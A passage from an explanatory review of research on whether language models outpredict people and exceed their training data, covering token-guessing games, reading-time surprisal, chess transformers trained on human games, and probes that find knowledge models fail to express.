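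Other features of the game made people look worse. Players could not enter a probability above 99%, even when the decoy seemed absurd. Rare decoys count heavily because the researchers divide by a tiny probability. A few overcautious answers can therefore ruin a score. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose significantly but people's hardly changed, which suggests that people were already answering coarsely. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the human score partly reflects people's trouble stating probabilities. They consider the game reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but not a precise measurement of it.

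From the two games together, they conclude that people are consistently worse at this task than fairly small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large.

### Practice, tokens and an earlier estimate

The players were beginners, so their scores may understate what people could do with practice. Seven of them guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they still scored between 26% and 32%. The researchers think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

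Five hours is still very little. When people call a Go program superhuman, they compare it with professionals who have trained for years, and nobody has trained for that long to guess tokens. But if the question is whether networks predict text better than the people who wrote it, ordinary people are a fair comparison, because they wrote most of it.

Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people. The website stopped players from entering strings that aren't tokens, but they still had to guess where a long word would break. The 2024 revision therefore also measures accuracy on only the tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, and the accuracy gap there is considerably narrower. It isn't clear why, because the filter removes both awkward fragments and many rare names, which models may know better than people do. In the perplexity game, keeping only the 84 questions whose answer was a whole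 word didn't change the conclusions.

The result also contradicts an often-cited estimate. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. The 12 comes from a 2017 study by Shen and others, in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predicting words. The researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They fitted a curve relating this ratio to perplexity for several weak language models, then extended it far beyond the best of them to the ratio for human-written sentences. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the estimate mainly because of this extrapolation. The ratings also measure how human a text sounds, which is a test of writing rather than prediction.

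A harder objection to answer is that the players were guessing deliberately. Our brains may predict words as we read, and those predictions may be better than the ones we can report when a website asks us for a percentage.

### Surprisal and reading times

People read a word faster when they could have predicted it, so reading speed gives some evidence about predictions they never put into words. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* gives the example of "shark", which people read faster after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" than after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a".

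*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a word is, and it equals the loss on that word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* reports that reading time grows roughly linearly with surprisal across many datasets. A drop in probability from 50% to 25% therefore adds about the same delay as a drop from 0.2% to 0.1%.

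Researchers usually get the probabilities they need to calculate surprisal from a language model. They could instead ask people to fill in blanks, but that works badly for unlikely words. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) give the example of "I purchased a", where an experiment might need many millions of participants to measure the difference in probability between two unlikely next words.

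Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer times the presses. Eye trackers record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) uses a standard collection of each kind: key presses from 181 people reading ten stories, and eye movements from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

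To score a language model, researchers first fit a formula that predicts reading times from things like the length and frequency of each word. The formula includes the same measures for the two previous words, because a hard word can slow the reader on the words that follow. Researchers then add the model's surprisal and see how much the fit improves. The effects are small. In Oh and Schuler's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in GPT-2 small's surprisal went with about 3 milliseconds more per word in self-paced reading and 4 in eye tracking.

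In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes the turning point in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The match with reading times improved over the first 2 billion of 300 billion training tokens, then declined. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) notes that GPT-2 small has become the standard choice for this research because both smaller and larger models fit reading times worse.

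Oh and Linzen's explanation is that current models predict words much better than readers can. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", followed by "Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while a reader who doesn't know the fact gives it 1%, or 6.6 bits. The reader slows down, but the model's surprisal predicts almost no slowdown.

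If this is right, reading times support the prediction claim without relying on how well people play a token-guessing game. But a model could also match readers badly for some other reason, so this support depends on the cause of the mismatch.

### Why better predictors match readers worse

Oh and Linzen think the main cause is memory. Models read far more text than any person (up to 15 trillion words for Meta's Llama 3), retain more of it, and can sometimes memorise a passage after only a handful of exposures. In one analysis of reading times, models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the difference was greater for larger models. In another study, training a model on some biology and physics textbooks helped it match readers who knew those subjects, but too much of this training made the match worse.

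Models also have a far better memory of the text in front of them. If a passage repeats, a model can assign nearly 100% probability to each word the second time, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also lose track of who did what in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and the models' surprisal doesn't accurately predict how much they slow down at "ate".

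The evidence for this second kind of memory is mixed. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) found that making models favour recent words improved their fit to reading times. But *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of limiting a model's memory, and none gave a statistically significant improvement. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, models learned language better when their memory of earlier words faded, but they matched reading times worse. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts that weren't designed to test memory.

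Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics about which words tend to follow one another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and programming the next eye movement takes 110 to 150 milliseconds. Readers therefore often commit to moving their eyes before they have fully worked out what the previous words mean. In data from 470 people, the frequencies of single words and word pairs tracked reading times best, and statistics over longer sequences did progressively worse. The Pythia models' predictions also tracked reading times best around the point in training when they most resembled these simple statistics.

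If Michaelov and Levy are right, reading times reflect what people can predict in a fraction of a second, and a model may match them badly because it uses context that a reader hasn't finished processing. People might predict better with time to think. They had that time in the games and still lost, although they had to enter their guesses in a format that a website could score. Neither kind of evidence is decisive alone, but they have different weaknesses and both suggest that models predict the next word better than people do.

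On some measures, larger models come closer to people. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares models' predictions with people's answers on 3,085 sentence openings, for each of which at least 100 people had supplied the next word. Larger models generally matched these answers better, but even the best-fitting model typically gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had supplied. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that larger models are better at guessing words that suit the meaning, but less sensitive to the simple word statistics that affect how quickly people recognise a word.

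Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suspected that researchers had been looking at the wrong layer. They turned hidden states from partway through 21 models into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In large models, these early predictions matched human data at least as well as the final predictions of small models did. For one set of stories, layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through improved the fit to self-paced reading more than three times as much as the last fifth did. The last layers fitted best when people had to choose between two next words, which is a slower task. A large network may therefore form a human-like prediction before it reaches its final one.

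### Where readers go back

Some of the difficulty people have in reading doesn't seem to come from failed prediction. A *garden-path sentence* is one whose opening leads readers to the wrong interpretation. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion," most people first think the hiker discovered a dog, then have to start again when they reach "was."

*What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, from the US National Science Foundation, describes an eye-tracking study of people reading confusing sentences. Language models predicted well how long people would pause on an unexpected word if they then kept reading forward, but did badly when people went back. Readers spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part, while the largest prediction from any model was 29 milliseconds. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may have enough memory to keep several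 interpretations available at once, so it has less need to start again. That would be an advantage over human readers, but the rereading data alone can't show that models have it, since people may reread for reasons that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, was never meant to capture.

### Memory retrieval inside transformers

Some of the internal workings of networks look similar to those of human readers, despite the differences described so far. Almost all current language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention. At each word, attention gives every earlier word a weight that determines how much information the network takes from it. Some psychologists think human readers do something similar. When readers reach a verb, for example, they search their memory for its subject, and they slow down if several nouns could fit.

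In *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, Ryu and Lewis (2022) measured how widely a model spreads its attention. Their measure, *attention entropy*, is 0 bits if all the weight is on one word and 2 bits if four words share it equally. They found that it predicts reading times independently of surprisal. Sutton points out in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, an article from the University of Michigan, where Lewis works, that the models were never trained to predict reading times.

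A pair of sentences discussed by Dotlačil and Takmaz shows what the measure adds:

- The firemen that called the residents attacked the house.
- The firemen that the residents called attacked the house.

People read "called" more slowly in the second sentence. GPT-2's surprisal at that word doesn't differ between the two sentences, because the structure of the second is already clear by then. But attention entropy is higher where people slow down. Dotlačil and Takmaz found a similar effect with another internal measure, energy, in a transformer of a different design.

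Oh and Schuler found that shifts in GPT-2's attention from one word to the next could predict self-paced reading times more strongly than surprisal did, with effects of up to 6.6 milliseconds per standard deviation. In eye-tracking data, the effects were weaker than those of surprisal. They note that an early result of this kind relied on selecting one part of the network that specialises in finding grammatical subjects. A network has so many internal patterns that some will resemble human data by chance. Oh and Schuler reduced this risk by testing their measures on held-out data, though it came from the same readers and texts.

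These findings count against the idea that networks are entirely unlike people. They also suggest that networks could outpredict people without reasoning better, by retrieving information much as readers do but from a far larger and more accurate memory.

### How a less able model can win

GPT-2 wrote less coherent text than people do, but even its smaller versions could compete with people at predicting the next word. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to account for all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from details that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

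A model can also outscore people while reasoning worse than they do, because the score is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on careful reasoning, and that people do 5 bits better than the model on each of those. Their advantage averages 0.05 bits per token. The model would still score better overall if it did just 0.06 bits better on each of the other 99, which it might do if it had learned more names and stock phrases. Its average score wouldn't show that it does much worse on the tokens that depend on reasoning.

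Language models predict the next word better than people, at least people with a few hours of practice, but the models in these experiments were plainly less able than the people they beat. At the time, some people still outscored language models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Today's far stronger models may well reason better than we do in some domains, but the evidence for that has to come from tasks that need reasoning. The contest also provides little evidence of hidden ability, because it scores the probabilities a model outputs.

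Language models' advantage over people at guessing the next word affects what researchers should expect to find inside a network. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2019 account of the views of Chris Olah, who studies the insides of networks. In that account, networks might become easier to understand as they approach human level and harder again once they pass it. Even small language models have already passed human level at the task they train on, so researchers who look inside one should expect it to hold knowledge about a text that they don't have.

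## Chess networks trained only on human games

Chess allows a direct comparison between a network and the people it learned from. Human players have ratings, and researchers can rate a network the same way, by having it play. They can also check any move with an engine far stronger than any person. Most web text doesn't allow such a comparison, because nobody knows how skilled its writers were at what they wrote about.

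Chess ratings are calculated from game results. On the common Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the possible points, and one rated 400 above about 91%. Lichess, the free website that supplied the games for most of this research, uses a similar system called Glicko-2.

Some chess networks are small base models. They train on game records written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learn only to predict what comes next. They get no reinforcement learning afterward, so any skill they have comes from predicting human games.

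### Outplaying every player in the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another only games by players up to 1300, and a third only games by players up to 1500. They named the networks ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. (Monroe and colleagues later gave almost the same name, Chessformer, to the unrelated design behind Maia-3.)

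The networks read and wrote one character at a time. Nobody gave them the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board, so they had to play from the list of moves so far. Each network played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels, with Lichess ratings of roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Elsewhere the paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450, but even at that rating it should score about 93% against the best players it learned from. Both networks therefore transcended their data, meaning they played better than the best single source in it, but only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not transcend its data.

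### Why copying falls short and voting works

Zhang and colleagues prove that perfect imitation can't beat the best player under some simple assumptions. Suppose that several players contribute equally to every position, and that a network with unlimited data learns to predict them perfectly. The probability it gives to each move is then the average of the players' probabilities. If it picks moves with those probabilities, its expected score is an average too. With k players,

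R(network) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a network trained on their games would find it 60% of the time, less often than the best player does.

A low temperature changes the result because it makes the most probable moves even more probable. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 0.5 squares them, which gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, or 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 after rescaling. At a temperature near zero, the network in effect takes a majority vote, playing the move that the players as a group would play most often.

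The difference adds up over a game. Suppose a game depends on five positions like this one, and the most popular move is right in each. The network gets all five right about 8% of the time at a temperature of 1, 37% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero.

The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose the right move in a position is to retreat the queen. One player retreats 40% of the time and otherwise grabs a poisoned pawn. Another also retreats 40% of the time but otherwise gives a pointless check. On average, the retreat gets 40% and each mistake gets 30%, so the retreat wins the vote even though each player usually gets the position wrong. If both players grabbed the pawn whenever they didn't retreat, the pawn grab would get 60%, and a network at a low temperature would blunder almost every time.

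One player's games can be enough to train a network that outplays that player, provided the player's mistakes are random. A player who usually finds the best move and sometimes picks a move at random will still play the best move most often over many games.

To see where the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, which makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they make one serious blunder and different players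 blunder in different places.

The effect is an old one. The average of a crowd's guesses at an animal's weight often beats nearly every individual guess, but that doesn't mean the crowd has discovered a new way of weighing animals. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, or that it reasons in new ways. Their result refutes the idea that a network can't outplay the people it imitates, but gives little support to the claim that the network reasons better than they do.

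### Where the advantage runs out

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because the players it was trained on disagreed less. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times and found less variety as the rating cap rose, which fits their explanation. But they compared only three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game because most positions after about move 16 occur only once.

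The network's own limits may matter as much. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on 16 million Lichess games, also one character at a time. It scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which he puts at about 1300. That implies a rating of around 1400, while the average rating in its training games was 1690. The two rating scales differ, so the comparison is inexact. Still, a network this small, playing without seeing the board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whoever it learns from.

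Maia, a family of networks that predict human moves, gives some support to this second explanation. Maia receives the position as input, so it doesn't need any capacity to work out where the pieces are. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of its nine versions plays better than the players it learned from. They compare playing against the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing against a committee of those players, because individual mistakes tend to average out. This version has had a Lichess rating of 1582 in slow games.

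Fast games against people give a smaller figure. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, a team led by a different Zhang) matched each human opponent with the version of Maia closest to their rating. Maia performed at 1251 against 1100-rated players. Against 2500-rated players, it performed at 2138, though the closest version had learned from players rated about 1900. The second estimate is rough because Maia lost most of those games. But if it is about right, averaging can still help well above 1500, and a shortage of disagreement isn't the whole reason that ChessFormer 1500 fell short.

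The same team built Allie, a network with 355 million parameters that learned from 91 million human games at all levels. Allie receives the players' ratings along with the moves, so its developers could set it to play like someone rated 2500, a level that only about one Lichess player in 250 reaches. Against opponents of that strength, it performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves at a temperature of 1, and at 2260 when it always played its most probable move. This form of voting added about 120 points but left Allie 240 points below the players it was supposed to imitate.

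Strong players look ahead before they move, while Allie has to predict the result of their thinking in one forward pass. The developers then added a search procedure that tried out about 50 continuations per position on average, using Allie's predictions of the next moves and of the winner. It searched more in positions where a person would have thought for longer. Allie's performance rose to 2528. Human games alone had therefore taught the network enough to compete with players of grandmaster strength, but only with search added.

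A network smaller than Allie can play far stronger chess than Allie did in a single forward pass. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) cites a network of 270 million parameters that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without any search. The main difference was that this network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, while Allie learned from human games.

Badanin's own network had 210 million parameters and learned from 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. In matches of 200 games, it beat every other public network he tested that had learned without rewards, preference training or search, including one 13 times larger. It reached 1837 on a scale based on Stockfish, and 1890 after further training on games by players rated 2200 or more. That scale isn't the Lichess one, so these figures show how far the network is from the engines but not whether it played worse than the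 people whose games it learned from.

The commenter titotal predicted that a network trained on human games would lose badly to an engine built to win. That still looks right, at least for networks that play without search. Chess fits the view that a network's skill levels off when it learns by imitation, as long as that level is a little above the individual players it learned from when they are weak and somewhat below them when they are very strong.

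### Finding the board inside the network

A game record doesn't show where the pieces stand, so a reader has to work it out by following every move from the start. Karvonen tested whether his network did this, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow others might also play plausibly for a while. In a sample of 100 games, 99.8% of the network's moves were legal, and every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't reciting games from memory.

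He trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe used the network's hidden state to classify its square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. The best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in games that were not used to train the probes or the network. Probes on a network with random weights reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are empty or hold their usual piece. The trained network's hidden state therefore encoded nearly the whole board position, although its input was only a list of moves.

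To find out whether the network used this map, Karvonen edited it. Let h be a hidden state and v the direction that a probe uses to detect a certain piece on a certain square. He replaced h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the change, and a negative α removes the piece. If the network was about to push its pawn from c2 to c3, for example, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". The game record stayed the same, so the text still implied that the pawn was there. He then drew five moves and checked whether they would be legal on a board without the pawn.

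Across 5,000 positions, only about 41% of the unedited network's moves were legal on the altered board, and most of the illegal ones used the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was imprecise, and in one example it also blurred the network's record of the other pawns. But the network's moves clearly reflected the change.

Later work makes the map look less dependable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 somewhat larger networks on chess games and, for every network, found legal sequences of moves that led it to reply with an illegal one. One network was trained on Karvonen's collection of human games by ordinary next-token prediction. An opponent playing random legal moves got it to make an illegal move in 10.7% of attempts.

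Balogh and Jelasity also built an opponent that chose whichever legal move most disrupted a board probe's reading. If a network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should often lead it to make illegal moves. Against a network trained on ten million random games, this opponent caused an illegal move in 54% of attempts, while one that moved at random did so in 67%. They conclude that in most of their networks, the board read by the probes has no causal role in predicting the next token.

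This seems to contradict Karvonen's findings, but the two sets of findings come from different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. Karvonen's board probes worked best at layer 12 of 16, and he made his edits mainly in the middle and later layers. A network could use its map of the board to choose a move and no longer need much of it by the last layer. That would explain both results, although nobody seems to have tested it on a single network.

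### Playing down to a weak player

Knowing how good a player is helps predict their next move. Karvonen trained another probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using the network's hidden states between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same probe on an untrained network. The network was never given any ratings, so it must have picked up signs of skill from the moves.

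He then tried to change the network's estimate. He averaged its hidden states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The difference is a *skill vector*, a direction from weak play towards strong play. He added a small multiple of it to the hidden states in several layers, at every character of the game record.

Across 5,000 games from the usual starting position against Stockfish's weakest setting, adding the vector raised the network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, counting draws as half a win. Subtracting the vector cut the win rate to 11.9%.

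The large improvement came when each game began with 20 random moves. The network won 16.7% of these games on its own and 43.2% with the skill vector. A smaller network with half as many layers improved from 15.7% to 31.3%.

According to Karvonen, a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between very bad players, so the network predicts more bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. The network was behaving like Yudkowsky's actress, who makes the mistakes of the person she is playing. Adding the vector restored about half of the performance lost after the random opening. The rest of the loss may be due to the unusual positions, which would make a network play worse whatever skill level it was imitating.

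The small gain in ordinary games is just as important. If the network had a lot of unused skill, the vector should have brought out some of it there too. Karvonen suggests that the network had little unused skill because it was trained on games by players who were already better than it was.

A chess network trained on human games can have more skill than its data or its play would suggest, for two unrelated reasons. First, it plays better than the people it learned from when their individual errors average out. This skill isn't hidden, because the network's output probabilities already favour the better moves. Second, it plays below its ability when it predicts a weak player's moves, and better moves appear once something changes its estimate of the player. Only the second case supports the claim that networks have hidden ability. Lowering the temperature won't necessarily improve play in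 that case, because the most probable move for a weak player may well be a bad one.

The experiments on Maia-2 also found better moves in a network set to play like a beginner, which is another case of underplaying. Jiao and colleagues got their largest improvement by retraining the final layer separately for each of 71 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and testing each version on positions that involved its own concept. On positions that involved other concepts, these versions did worse on average than the original network at every rating setting except the lowest. The network contained the knowledge, but the retraining didn't produce one network that played better overall. The concepts also describe only the current position, so the experiments don't show whether the network at its weakest setting keeps any ability to plan several moves ahead.

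### Getting further than a vote

The proof that copying can't beat the best player assumes that every player contributes equally to the training moves in every position, which real players don't. Suppose a test is half openings and half endgames. Anna gets 90% of endgames right and 50% of openings, and Ben does the reverse, so each scores 70% overall. If each supplied half of the training moves in both phases, a perfect imitator would also score 70%. But if Anna supplied 80% of the endgame moves and Ben 80% of the opening moves, the imitator would get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% in each phase, beating both of them overall at a temperature of 1, without any vote.

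Abreu and colleagues give the general condition for two sources, A and B. The average over the test of

(A's score − B's score) × (A's share of the data − B's share)

has to be positive, which means that whoever is better at something must also tend to supply more of the data on it. In their invented world, enough simulated experts who kept to their own subjects could together train a network to near-perfect accuracy, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

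Combining knowledge proved much harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on single facts from different experts, along with 80,000 examples of two linked facts that one expert knew. They then asked questions that required combining facts from two experts. The model had learned almost all of the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rephrasing the training text in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

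When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into an easier kind of problem, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert already knew. Their scheme also leaves out what they call skill discovery, in which a model would learn something that none of its sources knew and that combining their knowledge would not produce.

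Chess offers a rough test of how well such networks handle situations their sources never faced. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines their play on unfamiliar boards and in variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, and Horde, in which one side has a large number of pawns. The networks could apply rules they knew to positions that broke other rules of ordinary chess, but their strategy carried over less well. They seem to have memorised strategies from their training games without being able to adapt them, even when the new puzzle was in some sense easier than the old one.

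## Facts a model can recognise but does not say

Karvonen's chess network played better after he changed its internal estimate of the players' strength. A question such as "Who is the author of this book?" involves no estimate that is as simple to change. But a model may recognise the right answer when it reads it, even if it would never write that answer itself. In the same way, people taking a quiz may recognise a name in a list of options that they wouldn't have recalled. If a model's hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs do, that supports the hidden ability claim.

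### Early searches for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a signal of truth in a model's hidden states without telling the probe which answers were right. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". They then trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 100%, and penalised it for settling on 50% for both. Probabilities of 90% and 10% would score well, while 90% and 80% would score badly. They reasoned that few things in a hidden state besides truth would flip so neatly between a statement and its opposite.

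Some other things do flip, though. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method may detect another prominent feature instead of knowledge. If a prompt mentions a character's opinion, for example, the character will agree with one statement and disagree with the other.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on answers labelled right or wrong, and reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model may encode the correct answer while writing an incorrect one. However, a probe can do well at this kind of test with little information about the facts. For example, when a model cannot identify a book's author, its hidden states may reflect its uncertainty. A probe that detects this and marks all the model's answers to the question as wrong will usually be right, without identifying the author.

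### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer ranks higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. A K of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as perfect knowledge of the fact.

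K depends on which scores are used. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of a "correct" verdict when the model is asked whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. Their *internal* score came from a probe that read the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and answer. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

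One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma, one of the models they tested, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

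### Answers that never came up

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models trained to follow instructions. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about who someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess.

For every question, the researchers collected the model's most probable answer and another 1,000 sampled at a temperature of 1. A larger model from a different family marked the answers. In 64% of cases the reference answer was missing from the samples, so they added it by hand.

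The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, using the model's correct answer to each and an incorrect one sampled from the same model. They removed questions that overlapped with the test, so any knowledge of who married whom had to come from the model rather than from the probe's training.

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small because P(True) did especially well for that model.

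For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where another wording of the right answer came up or the model gave the reference answer a probability of at least 1%.

The practical gain was smaller than the 40% suggests. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. But a perfect judge could have scored 44.3% from the samples alone, so the probe often missed a right answer that was there. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. K can rise a lot when a right answer moves from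 fiftieth place to fifth, even if the model still gets the question wrong.

### A model that always answers yes

Sometimes the knowledge a model fails to express is much closer to its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so it got exactly 50% right.

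A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe had trained only on arguments with other logical structures, so it hadn't memorised the patterns it was tested on.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the output logits. When a model has to choose between two words, its answer depends on the margin

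m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

and it answers YES whenever m is above zero. With no probe and no training, the margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Most of the verdict had therefore reached the output. The trouble was that every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If valid conclusions have margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, the model will say YES to all of them, even though a threshold of 3 would separate them.

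Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each structure. Setting the threshold so that half the answers were YES worked just as well and required no labelled answers. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also brought accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin close to zero and mostly kept the conclusions in the same order.

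The larger Qwen3 models had less to recover:

| Model | Correct in free answers | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Correct with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the verdict directly from its logits avoided the problem.

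### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model answers no better than chance:

- *Miscalibrated*: the margin ranks the answers well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Changing one number repairs the outputs.
- *Concealed*: the probe ranks the answers well, but the margin doesn't. Recovering the verdict requires access to the hidden states.
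- *Absent*: neither ranks them well, so the probe has nothing useful to recover.

On the logic questions, the 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated. The probe did slightly better than the margin, which suggests that the model also had a little knowledge that its output did not show.

The logic test has a weakness, because some invalid conclusions sound odd on their own. A probe given only the conclusion reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matched probe that was also given the premises. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged. In those cases, the AUC was 0.592 with the conclusion alone and 0.915 with the full input.

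To remove this cue completely, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model is asked whether a given final position is right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

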